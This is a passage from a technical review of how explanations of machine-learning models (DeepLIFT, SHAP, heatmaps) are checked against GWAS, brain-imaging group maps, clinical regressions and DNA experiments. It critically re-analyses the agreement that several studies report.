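Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*. Their network, DeepGP, has a separate branch for each of the 22 non-sex chromosomes. Each branch reads the SNPs along its chromosome in both directions, and later layers combine the results with age, sex and six measures of ancestry.

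DeepGP was trained on UK Biobank participants of European ancestry to predict type 2 diabetes, stroke and six diagnoses of the heart and arteries, such as coronary artery disease and atrial fibrillation. Each disease had equal numbers of cases and controls. The probability that the model ranks a random case above a random control was 0.64 for type 2 diabetes and 0.68 to 0.76 for the other diseases. A standard additive genetic score with the same covariates reached 0.60 to 0.70.

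DeepGP could not take all 13.3 million available variants as inputs, so Zhu and colleagues reduced them in two steps:

1. They ran a GWAS on the training set and kept the SNPs with a p-value below 0.05.
2. Within each group of correlated SNPs, they kept the one with the smallest p-value and removed neighbours that had an $r^2$ above 0.7 with it.

About 100,000 SNPs remained per disease. After training, the researchers scored these SNPs with DeepLIFT and plotted the scores against the chi-square statistics from the GWAS on the training set.

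The strongest GWAS signals for atrial fibrillation (near *PITX2*) and type 2 diabetes (near *TCF7L2*) also had high attributions, and many earlier studies support both associations. For coronary artery disease, the rank correlation between attributions and chi-square was only about 0.03 across all input SNPs, but 0.71 among those that passed the genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

### What the GWAS filter does to the comparison

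The filter helps explain the difference between these two correlations. Of 13.3 million variants, about 660,000 would have a p-value below 0.05 even if none were associated with the disease, so many of the input SNPs are probably chance hits. These chance hits have similar chi-squares, with half between 3.84 and 5.02. When SNPs differ so little in GWAS strength, even a small error in the attributions can scramble their ranking.

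A rough calculation shows that the same amount of error could produce a high correlation in one group and a low one in the other. The square root of chi-square is the size of the estimated effect in standard errors. Among unassociated SNPs that pass the filter, it has a standard deviation of 0.34. Suppose that it has a standard deviation of 3 among the significant SNPs, and that each attribution equals this value plus random error, also with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is then

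$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.34}{\sqrt{0.34^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.11$$

for the significant and the unassociated SNPs respectively. The reported 0.03 is lower still, but most of the drop needs no biological explanation. A second GWAS on different people could not reproduce the order of unassociated SNPs either.

The filter can also create agreement, because it selects SNPs with chance associations in the training set and the network then learns from the same people. Zhu and colleagues kept their test set out of the filter, so this does not inflate the reported accuracy, but it affects the comparison with chi-square because those statistics come from the training set. Chi-squares from people outside the training set would give a fairer comparison.

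Most SNPs that act only through balanced interactions never reach the network, because each has only a 5% chance of passing the filter. Both SNPs in a pair would pass about one time in 400. DeepGP can model interactions, but the comparison could reveal only interactions between SNPs that each had at least a weak association of their own in the training data.

The correlation of 0.71 is also uncertain because the SNPs used to calculate it may not be independent. Neighbouring SNPs with a correlation of up to 0.84 can both remain after the second step, so one strong region can contribute several points with high values on both measures. If the SNPs represented 20 independent regions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9.

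### Strong associations with low scores

Several SNPs with a high chi-square had low attributions, especially for atherosclerosis, coronary artery disease and myocardial infarction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these SNPs add little to the prediction once the model has the correlated SNPs and the covariates. This is plausible because the filter leaves many correlated neighbours, which can all have a high chi-square because of the same signal. Summing the attributions within each region would show whether the model missed the signal or got it from a neighbouring SNP.

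SNPs with a rarer letter at a frequency of 1% to 5% did not reach high scores either, particularly for atherosclerosis, myocardial infarction and heart failure. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from rare variants when there are few cases. The scoring method could contribute too. If a linear network gives a SNP the weight $w$ per copy and its rarer letter has frequency $p$, the average absolute DeepLIFT score with the average genotype as the reference is

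$$S = |w|\,E|x - 2p| = 4p(1-p)^2\,|w|$$

The square root of the expected chi-square is instead proportional to $|w|\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$. If analysts average absolute scores over people, as Sharma and colleagues did, a SNP with a frequency of 3% therefore gets only about half the score of a SNP with a frequency of 30% and the same chi-square. Some of the low scores would then appear even if the network had learned every effect perfectly.

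### High scores without significant associations

For type 2 diabetes, SNPs near the genes *PDIA5* and *MPG* had high attributions but were not significant in the GWAS. *PDIA5* helps regulate a stress response in cells, and failure of this response may damage the cells that produce insulin. Zhu and colleagues describe the gene's direct role in diabetes as an unconfirmed hypothesis. They also note that DeepLIFT has no calibrated false-positive rate.

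These SNPs could have high attributions because of ordinary additive associations that a larger GWAS would find, rather than because of interactions. Zhu and colleagues balanced the data by discarding most of the people without the disease, which reduced the power of the GWAS. When 2.5% to 9.8% of a cohort have a disease, using all the controls instead of an equal number raises the expected chi-square of an associated SNP by a factor of 1.8 to 1.95. A SNP with a chi-square of 20 in the balanced data would then reach 36 to 39, well above the genome-wide threshold of just under 30.

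The SNP's high attribution could also be noise. With about 100,000 SNPs and almost no correlation between attributions and chi-square across them, we would expect some unassociated SNPs to score high by chance. The plausible role of *PDIA5* is only weak evidence against chance, because Zhu and colleagues looked up the gene's function after the SNP had ranked high. A simple first test would be to look up the SNP in a larger diabetes GWAS.

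Zhu and colleagues also use a simulation to illustrate how attributions can favour interacting SNPs with weaker associations. However, they chose the interacting SNPs from those with the largest separate effects, so the simulation does not show that DeepGP can find SNPs without any association of their own.

### The identification ratio in the openSNP study

Researchers can also compare attributions with published associations from other cohorts. In *Identifying genes associated with phenotypes using machine and deep learning*, Muneeb, Ascher and Myung (2026) did this for 30 traits from openSNP, a website where people share their genotypes and report their own traits. They used the GWAS Catalog, a public database of published associations, as the reference.

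openSNP is a difficult source. *Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes* (2026) describes inconsistent trait labels, different genotyping platforms and uneven genotype completeness. It also warns that ancestry is probably entangled with the platform and with missing data, so a model could learn technical differences instead of biology.

Muneeb and colleagues ranked the SNPs in their training data by p-value and kept between 50 and 10,000 of them. They then trained 21 conventional machine learning models and 80 deep learning models on each trait. For the best deep models, they removed one SNP at a time and measured the loss in performance. For the conventional models, they used importance scores such as the size of the weights.

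The abstract reports a mean "gene identification ratio" of 0.84, but the article defines this ratio in two ways. Both count the catalogue SNPs that appear among the models' top-ranked SNPs. The first divides this count by the number of catalogue SNPs in the genotype data. The second, which gives 0.84, divides it by the number of catalogue SNPs that passed the p-value filter.

| Trait | Catalogue SNPs in the data | Left after the filter | Top-ranked by the models | First ratio | Second ratio |
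|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 408 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 193 | 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Cholesterol | 130 | 38 | 31 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Depression | 82 | 24 | 24 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Attached or free earlobes | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Over all 30 traits, the first ratio averages about 0.12. The second is undefined for ten traits because no catalogue SNPs passed the filter. For the other 20, the published ratios average 0.81. The figure of 0.84 comes from pooling these traits, with 152 of 181 SNPs found. In 12 of the 20, the filter left three or fewer catalogue SNPs, so a single SNP can change a trait's ratio from 0 to 1. Muneeb and colleagues warn that such traits can distort the average.

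The ratio that a random ranking would reach depends on how many SNPs count as top-ranked, which the article does not specify. If a list contains a fraction $f$ of the model's input SNPs, a random ranking will put the same fraction of the catalogue SNPs on it. Muneeb and colleagues also combined the lists of up to six models, chosen by three measures of performance for each kind of model. If all six used the same inputs, six independent random lists would together contain a fraction

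$$1 - (1-f)^6$$

of the catalogue SNPs. This equals 0.84 when $f$ is about 26%. Random rankings would therefore match the reported ratio if each list included the top quarter of the inputs.

The lists were probably long. For depression, the lists from two of the best models each included all 24 remaining catalogue SNPs, although no model distinguished cases from controls well. Better classifiers did not find noticeably more catalogue SNPs. Across the 30 traits, the correlations between classification performance and the number of catalogue SNPs found ranged from −0.18 to 0.11, all compatible with zero.

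The filter, an ordinary association test, did most of the selection, keeping only 181 of the 1,425 catalogue SNPs. A random choice of 10,000 SNPs for every trait would have kept about 116. The excess could reflect real associations. But Muneeb and colleagues repeated the filter in five training splits, and if the count of 181 combines them, more than 116 would be expected by chance. Either way, the ratio of 0.84 does not show that the importance scores separated known associations from the other SNPs that passed the filter.

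### Boosted trees and the weight of chicken testicles

*Automated interpretable artificial intelligence genomic prediction with AIGP* (*Genome Research*, 2026) provides clearer evidence of overlap, although its model was not a deep network. The study applied SHAP to LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The trait was the testicular weight of broiler chickens at 90 days of age, and the data covered 1,881 birds and 124,683 SNPs (*Supplemental Tables*, 2026).

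The average SHAP values had a correlation of 0.47 with GWAS significance. The SHAP and GWAS rankings shared three of their top five SNPs, five of their top ten and 14 of their top 20. Two random lists of 20 SNPs would share about 0.003 SNPs on average, so chance cannot explain the overlap.

The study names four SNPs as examples of strong signals that both methods found, but two of them may represent the same signal. Those two are on chromosome 28, only about 144,000 base pairs apart, in or near a region with a strong known association.

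The way decision trees learn also favours agreement with a GWAS. A tree first splits on the SNP that most improves the prediction by itself, which in the first tree is essentially the SNP with the strongest marginal association. Later trees fit the remaining error, but each still starts with the single SNP that most reduces it. A tree model can therefore match the top GWAS results without using any interactions.

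The model predicted the trait poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual weights was 0.18 before tuning and 0.27 after, so even the tuned model explained only about 7% of the variance. The overlap shows that a weak predictor can still identify the strongest associations if a few SNPs have large effects.

*Automated interpretable artificial intelligence genomic prediction with AIGP* attributes the SNPs found only by SHAP to small additive effects or rare letters, combined with nonlinear effects or interactions. Rarity is a doubtful explanation because, in an additive model with independent SNPs, SHAP values follow the same formula as the DeepLIFT scores above, so a rare letter lowers the average score more than it lowers the square root of chi-square. Interactions could explain these SNPs, but the study did not calculate SHAP interaction values for pairs because that would have taken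 too much computation. Birds with the same genotype at a SNP could have different SHAP values there, which suggests that the model uses combinations of SNPs. However, those combinations could come from noise or from a missing variant in LD with both SNPs.

### Ancestry predictions and allele frequencies

When a model predicts ancestry instead of a disease, the natural comparison is with $F_{ST}$, a measure of how much the frequency of a DNA letter differs between populations. In its simplest form, for populations of equal size,

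$$F_{ST} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $p$ is the frequency in each population and $\bar p$ is the average. If a letter has a frequency of 10% in one population and 90% in another, $F_{ST}$ is 0.64. With frequencies of 45% and 55%, it is 0.01. For two populations, this is the squared correlation between the letter and the population label, so $F_{ST}$ is a measure of marginal association.

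Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026), in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, trained a network to assign 2,322 people from the Thousand Genomes Project, a public reference dataset, to 24 populations using 229,986 SNPs. The ten SNPs with the highest average DeepLIFT scores were all in the top 7% by $F_{ST}$. Ten random SNPs would almost never all fall in the top 7%, but that group contains about 16,000 SNPs. The result shows that the network used SNPs that differ between populations, but not that it ranked them in the same order as $F_{ST}$.

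Some of this agreement comes from the model's design. The model is a Diet Network, in which a second network generates each SNP's first-layer weights from that SNP's genotype frequencies in every population. Two SNPs with identical genotype frequencies would therefore get identical first-layer weights. These frequencies are closely related to the ones used to calculate $F_{ST}$.

The training method adds to the effect. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues hid a random 99.5% of the SNPs at each training step so that the network would still work on datasets with missing SNPs. In a linear model with squared error, this is equivalent to ridge regression with a penalty of

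$$\lambda = \frac{0.995}{0.005} = 199$$

for standardised SNPs. In the earlier example of a causal SNP and a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9, the neighbour would then get 90% of the causal SNP's weight, the same ratio as between their marginal associations. The networks in the Estonian schizophrenia study, which hid 99% of the SNPs, may have correlated highly with the GWAS across the genome for the same reason.

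The attributions also showed how the network assigned its labels, which $F_{ST}$ cannot show. For most populations, the network used positive evidence from typical SNPs, but for four populations with mixed ancestry, including Puerto Ricans, it mainly ruled out the alternatives. Most of the networks also labeled an input without genetic information as Puerto Rican. This describes how the model works and is not a fact about Puerto Ricans.

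An earlier version of the model was trained on a different set of genotypes from the same project. Some SNPs with high attributions in that version differed between populations in unexpected ways, because of inconsistencies in the genotype data that the usual quality checks had missed. These SNPs were associated with the population labels in the data, so a statistic calculated from the same genotypes would have confirmed the association. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues therefore switched to sequencing data.

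They also tested faithfulness by shuffling the highest-ranked SNPs between people and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Saliency did clearly worse than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, although it had the highest combined score in the height study of Reynolds and Pan. The tests measure different things. Saliency ignores how far a person's genotype is from the baseline. That distance matters for explaining the person's prediction, but including it can push rarer variants down a global ranking.

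### Where attributions and association statistics agree

| Cohort | Model | Method | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, diabetes and HbA1c (Sharma and colleagues) | Network with two hidden layers | DeepLIFT | Peaks on chromosome 10, by eye | Highest peak matches for both traits |
| UK Biobank, coronary artery disease (Zhu and colleagues) | DeepGP | DeepLIFT | Rank correlation with chi-square | About 0.03 over all input SNPs; 0.71 among significant SNPs |
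| openSNP, 30 traits (Muneeb and colleagues) | 101 conventional and deep models | SNP removal, weights and tree importance | Share of catalogue SNPs among top-ranked SNPs | 0.84 of those left after the filter; about 0.12 of all in the data |
| 1,881 chickens, testicular weight (*Automated interpretable artificial intelligence genomic prediction with AIGP*) | LightGBM | SHAP | Correlation with GWAS significance; shared top SNPs | 0.47; 14 of the top 20 |
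| Thousand Genomes Project, ancestry (Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues) | Diet Network | DeepLIFT | $F_{ST}$ rank of the top ten SNPs | All in the top 7% |

Attributions and association results agree most clearly where the associations are strong. The schizophrenia study also fits this pattern, since its GWAS found nothing significant and the top regions from the two analyses did not match. Strong signals stand out from the noise in both analyses, while the ranking of weak signals changes easily. This suggests that attributions can recover associations that a GWAS already detects with confidence, but it gives little reason to trust a high attribution score where the GWAS finds nothing.

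We cannot tell from these results how much of the agreement depends on deep learning, because two of the studies used association statistics to help choose the inputs and a third used them to help generate the weights. A penalised linear regression on the same SNPs would be a useful comparison. If its weights matched the GWAS as closely as the network's attributions did, we could learn nothing from the agreement about the network's more complex abilities. Zhu and colleagues had already trained a logistic regression on the same SNPs to compare its accuracy, so they could have made this comparison with little extra work.

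Researchers could test whether the SNPs that only the attributions ranked highly are discoveries by training the network on one group of people and checking those SNPs in another, with single-SNP tests for missed additive effects and pairwise tests for interactions. None of the five studies did this. The DeepCOMBI paper checked its hits against later GWAS, but those hits had already passed a conventional association test.

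## Comparison with group statistics in brain imaging and clinical data

Brain researchers have a counterpart to the GWAS. To find out where a disease changes the brain, they test every voxel (a small cube of the scan) for a difference between patients and controls. In voxel-based morphometry (VBM), software aligns all scans to a common template and estimates the amount of grey matter at each voxel. The analyst then fits the same regression everywhere:

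$$G_v = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_C C$$

Here $G_v$ is the amount of grey matter at voxel $v$, $D$ is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, and $C$ holds covariates such as age and sex. The voxels that remain significant after correction for multiple testing form a group map. Like a GWAS, this map shows marginal associations.

Single studies are often small, so researchers pool them. Many articles publish only the coordinates where the difference was greatest. Activation likelihood estimation (ALE) treats each coordinate as the centre of a blob of probability and combines the studies:

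$$\mathrm{ALE}(v) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - M_i(v)\big)$$

where $M_i(v)$ is the probability that a location reported by study $i$ really lies at voxel $v$. A voxel gets a high value if many studies report a location nearby, which need not be where the disease destroys the most tissue.

### Heatmaps of Alzheimer's classifiers

The first researchers to explain Alzheimer's classifiers mostly compared heatmaps with known regions by eye, as *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* noted in 2019. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues later measured the agreement, and they summarise the results in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2025). They trained five kinds of 3D convolutional network on scans from 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 controls. The best network classified 87% of people correctly. They compared the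 heatmaps with an activation likelihood estimation (ALE) map of 773 locations from 77 studies.

They measured the match with the Dice coefficient, which for two sets of voxels $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no voxels. The table also includes a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, as a simple baseline.

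| Model | Map | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | 0.550 |
| Convolutional network | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 |
| Convolutional network | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.502 |
| Linear SVM | Weights | 0.479 |
| Linear SVM | Activation pattern | 0.363 |

The two SVM results come from different versions of the work. The preprint, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022), used the SVM's weights, while the journal article, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease* (2023), used activation patterns. This change increased integrated gradients' lead over the SVM from 0.07 to 0.19. Relevance propagation was ahead of the weights by only 0.02, so the conclusion that deep networks produce more meaningful maps than linear models depends heavily on the choice of linear map.

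The activation pattern's low score is surprising. For a least-squares classifier, the pattern would amount to a group comparison in the same scans. An SVM is fitted differently, but its pattern should still resemble the group differences more than its weights do. The pattern nevertheless matched the meta-analysis less well than the weights did, which suggests that the Dice score also depends on other properties of a map, such as its smoothness and extent. A VBM map of the same 502 people would show how well a conventional analysis of these scans matches the meta-analysis.

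For each map, the researchers also tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold and reported the one with the highest overlap with the key. This selection requires a key, as does the tuning of PatternLocal. Larger maps also overlap more by chance. Two random maps that each cover a tenth of the brain have an expected Dice of about 0.1, and two that each cover half have an expected Dice of about 0.5.

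In one respect, this comparison is stronger than most in genetics. The 77 studies were independent of the dataset that supplied the scans, so a chance pattern in the 502 people could not raise the values in both maps.

### How much similarity comes without learning the disease

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, added controls that help to interpret such scores. They trained convolutional networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people with the same distribution of age, sex and scanning site. The model ranked a random patient above a random healthy person with probability 0.91. They then averaged the relevance propagation maps of all correctly classified patients and compared the average with an ALE map using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for maps with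 the same pattern.

| Map | Similarity to the ALE map |
|---|---|
| Dementia classifier | 0.64 |
| Network that classifies sex | 0.41 |
| Network with randomised weights | 0.40 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 |

A network with random weights has learned nothing about dementia, but its map still scored 0.40, so the dementia map's score of 0.64 has to be judged against 0.40 rather than zero. The gap of 0.24 is evidence that training on dementia made the map more like the known pattern. A study that reported only the 0.64 would make the match look much better than it is.

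The structure of the scans may explain why the random network's maps resemble a dementia map. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, found that relevance propagation with its usual settings tends to highlight high-contrast areas, such as the edges of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Dementia enlarges the ventricles, so a method that marks their edges in every scan will partly match a dementia map.

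The nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus ranked highest in both the dementia map and the ALE map of Leonardsen and colleagues. But the hippocampus, which is central to Alzheimer's disease, was not among the top regions of the dementia map. Leonardsen and colleagues think the network may detect shrinkage from the gaps around a region, which would place the relevance next to the hippocampus instead of on it. If they are right, the dementia map is a fair description of the network, and the two maps differ because the ALE map marks the tissue that shrinks.

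### Why a faithful heatmap can miss much of the group map

A group map should include every region that differs between patients and controls, but a classifier can do without many of them. Suppose that a disease shrinks ten regions of equal size by two standard deviations each, and that the sizes of any two regions have a correlation of 0.7 among people with the same diagnosis. The best classifier that uses $k$ regions then has an accuracy of

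$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + 0.7(k-1)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One region gives 84.1%, three give 86.8% and all ten give 87.9%. A network that used only three regions would lose about one percentage point. A perfect heatmap of this network would have a Dice coefficient of $2 \times 3/(3 + 10) = 0.46$ with the group map, lower than any of the three heatmap scores that Wang and colleagues report. A moderate score can therefore come from a good attribution of an economical network or from a poor attribution of a network that uses everything.

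Real classifiers seem to differ in the regions they use. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the same single slices of brain scans. They applied eleven attribution methods and compared the top 10% of pixels. On coronal slices, which show the brain from the front, the two networks' maps overlapped with a Dice coefficient of 0.67 for LIME and 0.64 for plain gradients. On sagittal slices, which show it from the side, the maps overlapped little or not at all, although the networks had similar balanced accuracies (69% and 66%).

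If two maps of equal size do not overlap, their Dice scores against a key of the same size add up to at most 1. At least one of the two sagittal maps would therefore have to score 0.5 or less, even if both were faithful. The differences could also arise partly because some attribution methods suit one architecture better than the other.

The group map depends on what the analyst measures. *Unravelling pathological ageing with brain age gap estimation*, a 2025 study, compared 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 18 controls. In 30% of regions, the groups differed significantly in the amount of cerebrospinal fluid. In 85%, they differed significantly in the deformation needed to fit each brain to the template. A heatmap could therefore match one of these maps well and the other badly.

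The same study compared SmoothGrad maps of networks that predict age with ordinary statistical tests on each region. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions significant in both analyses divided by the number significant in at least one. Overlap between the regions that distinguished patients from controls was generally low, but this is at most weak evidence against the attributions, because the networks had learned to predict age, not disease. Agreement was almost perfect for the effect of age on grey matter in the schizophrenia dataset. This is also weak evidence for the attributions, because nearly every region was significant in both analyses, and two unrelated lists of that length would have agreed too.

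Some diseases have no group map to compare with a heatmap. In *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict six kinds of brain pathology confirmed at autopsy. Voxel-based morphometry found differences for amyloid, tau and cerebral amyloid angiopathy, but not for Lewy bodies or TDP-43, two kinds of abnormal protein deposit. A heatmap for Lewy bodies could therefore show either noise or a pattern too complex for a test of single voxels to detect, and group statistics can't be used to tell which.

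Group maps also can't show whether a heatmap is right for one patient. Leonardsen and colleagues therefore tested whether individual maps help predict who will develop dementia. Among 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, the dementia network's output predicted who would develop dementia within five years with an AUC of 0.889. Adding a summary of each person's heatmap raised the AUC to 0.903, so the maps contained a little information beyond the network's output.

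### Matching regions for the wrong reason

A network can use the right region of an image but the wrong property of that region. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) found that classification improved when software first removed the skull from the image, a common preparation step. The researchers also trained networks on binarised scans, in which every voxel is black or white and little remains except shapes and outlines. The average heatmaps closely resembled those of networks trained on the full scans.

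The networks may therefore rely mainly on the brain's outline, which depends partly on the software that removed the skull, rather than on the contrast between tissues. Some of this shape information reflects the disease, since Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. But a heatmap shows only where the network gets its information, so a good match with a group map would not show how much the classification depends on how the skull was removed.

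Siegel and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguity by changing what the network predicts. The sizes of brain regions correlate across the brain, so a network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus could infer it from the ventricles. Using scans from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants, they calculated the main components of variation in other regions and subtracted the part of each target that these components predict. Networks learned to predict the corrected targets, but their performance fell to about zero when the researchers masked the target region.

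On brain scans, Grad-CAM often failed to highlight the right region, and relevance propagation often highlighted unrelated regions as well as the right one. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On photographs, however, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM outperformed SmoothGrad, so a method's performance on ordinary images does not reliably predict its performance on brain scans.

Attribution outside the target region can be correct, because the correction that Siegel and colleagues apply can create suppressors. They treat all such attribution as an error of the method. The corrected target is $T = V - bP$, where $V$ is the measured volume and $P$ is the shared component. A network can measure $V$ from the target region alone, but to predict $T$ it has to estimate $P$ from the rest of the brain and subtract it. If the shared component accounts for half of the variance in $V$, the target region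 alone explains 50% of the variance in $T$, and the target region and the rest of the brain together explain all of it. Masking the target region would still reduce performance to zero, since $T$ cannot be predicted from $P$ alone. Masking everything except the target region would show how much the networks use other regions. If SmoothGrad is faithful, its concentrated maps suggest that the networks make little use of them.

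The choice of attribution method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues applied several methods to one age-prediction network and compared the results for patients with multiple sclerosis and healthy people. The ventricles mattered more to the predictions for patients according to relevance propagation, but less according to SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT. Both differences were statistically significant, so significance did not show which method described the network correctly.

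### SHAP and regression in clinical tables

In clinical tables, the usual baseline is a regression with a coefficient for each risk factor. SHAP and regression can rank the factors differently even when they describe the same model. In a logistic regression with coefficient $b$ for a yes-or-no factor that a share $q$ of patients have, the average absolute unconditional SHAP value on the log-odds scale is

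$$2q(1-q)\,|b|$$

The table compares a rare, strong factor with a common, weak one in an invented example. The standardised coefficient is $|b|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the absolute value of the coefficient multiplied by the factor's standard deviation.

| Factor | Share of patients | Odds ratio | Standardised coefficient | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2% | 5 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
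| Common | 40% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The rare factor ranks first by odds ratio and by standardised coefficient, but its SHAP value is a third of the common factor's. An analyst who compared a network's SHAP ranking with a list of odds ratios could mistake this difference for a nonlinear effect. Calculating SHAP values for the regression as well would make the comparison fair.

Established risk factors can also be unreliable for checking attributions, because their association with the outcome depends on which people are in the dataset. Martin and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Its inputs included age, sex, education, score on the MMSE cognitive test, and *APOE4*, a well-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. SHAP ranked the MMSE first. This agrees with the group averages, which were 25.7 out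 of 30 for people who later developed dementia and 27.3 for the others, but a low score is a symptom of decline rather than a cause of it.

The strength of *APOE4*'s association with disease depends on which patients are compared. In the data that Martin and colleagues used to train their diagnostic networks, 63% of people with Alzheimer's disease carried *APOE4*, compared with 33% of healthy people, an odds ratio of 3.4. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, 55% of those who progressed to dementia carried it, compared with 50% of those who did not, an odds ratio of only 1.2. These people were all impaired already, and those without *APOE4* had presumably become impaired for other reasons. The outcome also included every kind of dementia. In a second cohort, where the outcome was Alzheimer's dementia, the odds ratio was 1.9. A model trained to predict progression in the first cohort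 could therefore be correct to give *APOE4* a low score, even though it is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Attributions and regression can also agree with each other and still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

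The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

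A hypothetical example shows why a comparison with association results would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that, with ordinary care, 10% of patients without asthma and 15% of patients with asthma would die, but that intensive care reduces the rate for patients with asthma to 6%. Asthma then has an odds ratio for death of 0.57 in the hospital's records, whereas with equal care it would be 1.59. If asthma is unrelated to the other features, a group test, a logistic regression and the SHAP values of an accurate network will all indicate that asthma lowers risk, and more data would only strengthen their agreement.

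In a narrow sense, the records reflect a causal effect, because asthma led to better treatment and so to fewer deaths. But the hospital needs to know what would happen to these patients without intensive care. If it used the model to send them home, their risk of death would rise from 6% to 15%.

Adding intensive care as a feature would not necessarily help. Among patients in intensive care, those without asthma are usually there because they are already very ill, so asthma could still look protective. Intensive care also comes after the decision to admit a patient, so the feature would not be available when that decision is made. Caruana and colleagues instead used a model whose feature contributions can each be plotted as a graph, so that doctors can recognise and correct an effect like that of asthma. This relies on medical knowledge from outside the data, which doctors have for asthma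 but may lack for a newly discovered risk factor.

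## Comparison with experiments on DNA and gene expression

The hospital records in the pneumonia example could not show what would happen to patients with asthma if doctors treated them differently. Molecular biologists can often answer that kind of question directly, by changing a piece of DNA and measuring the result. Researchers can then check a model's attributions against these causal effects, at least for the process the experiment measured.

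That process is usually gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from a gene. A promoter at the start of the gene and enhancers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of letters away, control expression. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of letters, or motifs, in both. Most GWAS hits lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins, so many probably act by changing expression.

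### Models that read DNA sequence

The networks in the earlier genetic studies took genotypes from many people and predicted a trait. Sequence-to-function models instead take a stretch of DNA and predict laboratory measurements along it, such as gene expression or accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins). *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that takes one million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements from many tissues and cell types.

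Most of these models learn by comparing thousands of places in a single reference genome. Their training data contain no differences between people, so linkage disequilibrium (LD) cannot cause them to attribute a causal variant's effect to a neighbouring variant. They can still attribute one motif's effect to another when the two tend to occur together across the genome.

In-silico mutagenesis scores a letter by changing it in the model's input. If $x$ is the sequence and $x^{(j \to b)}$ is the same sequence with letter $b$ at position $j$, the score is

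$$A_{j \to b} = f\big(x^{(j \to b)}\big) - f(x)$$

Each position gets three scores, one for each alternative letter, so scanning a million letters takes three million predictions. AlphaGenome needs up to a second for each prediction, so a full scan could take about a month on one processor, and analysts usually scan short windows. A gradient covers all positions in one pass, but it describes tiny changes that DNA cannot undergo. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, explain that this adds noise to gradient scores, and that the scores can be unstable even when a model predicts well.

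In-silico mutagenesis scores a possible mutation by how much it changes the model's prediction, so the score is faithful to the model by construction. If the score disagrees with a well-measured experimental effect, usually either the model is wrong or it predicts something different from what the experiment measured. This makes disagreements easier to interpret than in brain imaging, where the attribution method may also be wrong.

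However, each score applies only to one change in one sequence. If a gene has two identical binding sites and either is enough for full expression, changing one has no effect and both get a score of zero. Avsec and colleagues describe the opposite case, an insertion that switches on the gene *TAL1* in a form of leukaemia. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters changed the predicted expression. After the insertion, two motifs affected the prediction: a binding site that the insertion creates, which earlier experiments had identified, and a nearby motif whose role is unknown. Analysts can look for such dependencies by changing two positions at once, but the number of pairs grows quickly with sequence length.

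### Reporter assays

In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers attach thousands of short DNA sequences to a reporter gene, give each an identifying barcode and put them into cells. They then measure how much RNA the cells make per DNA copy. If two sequences differ by one letter, the difference in RNA is the causal effect of changing that letter in the assay.

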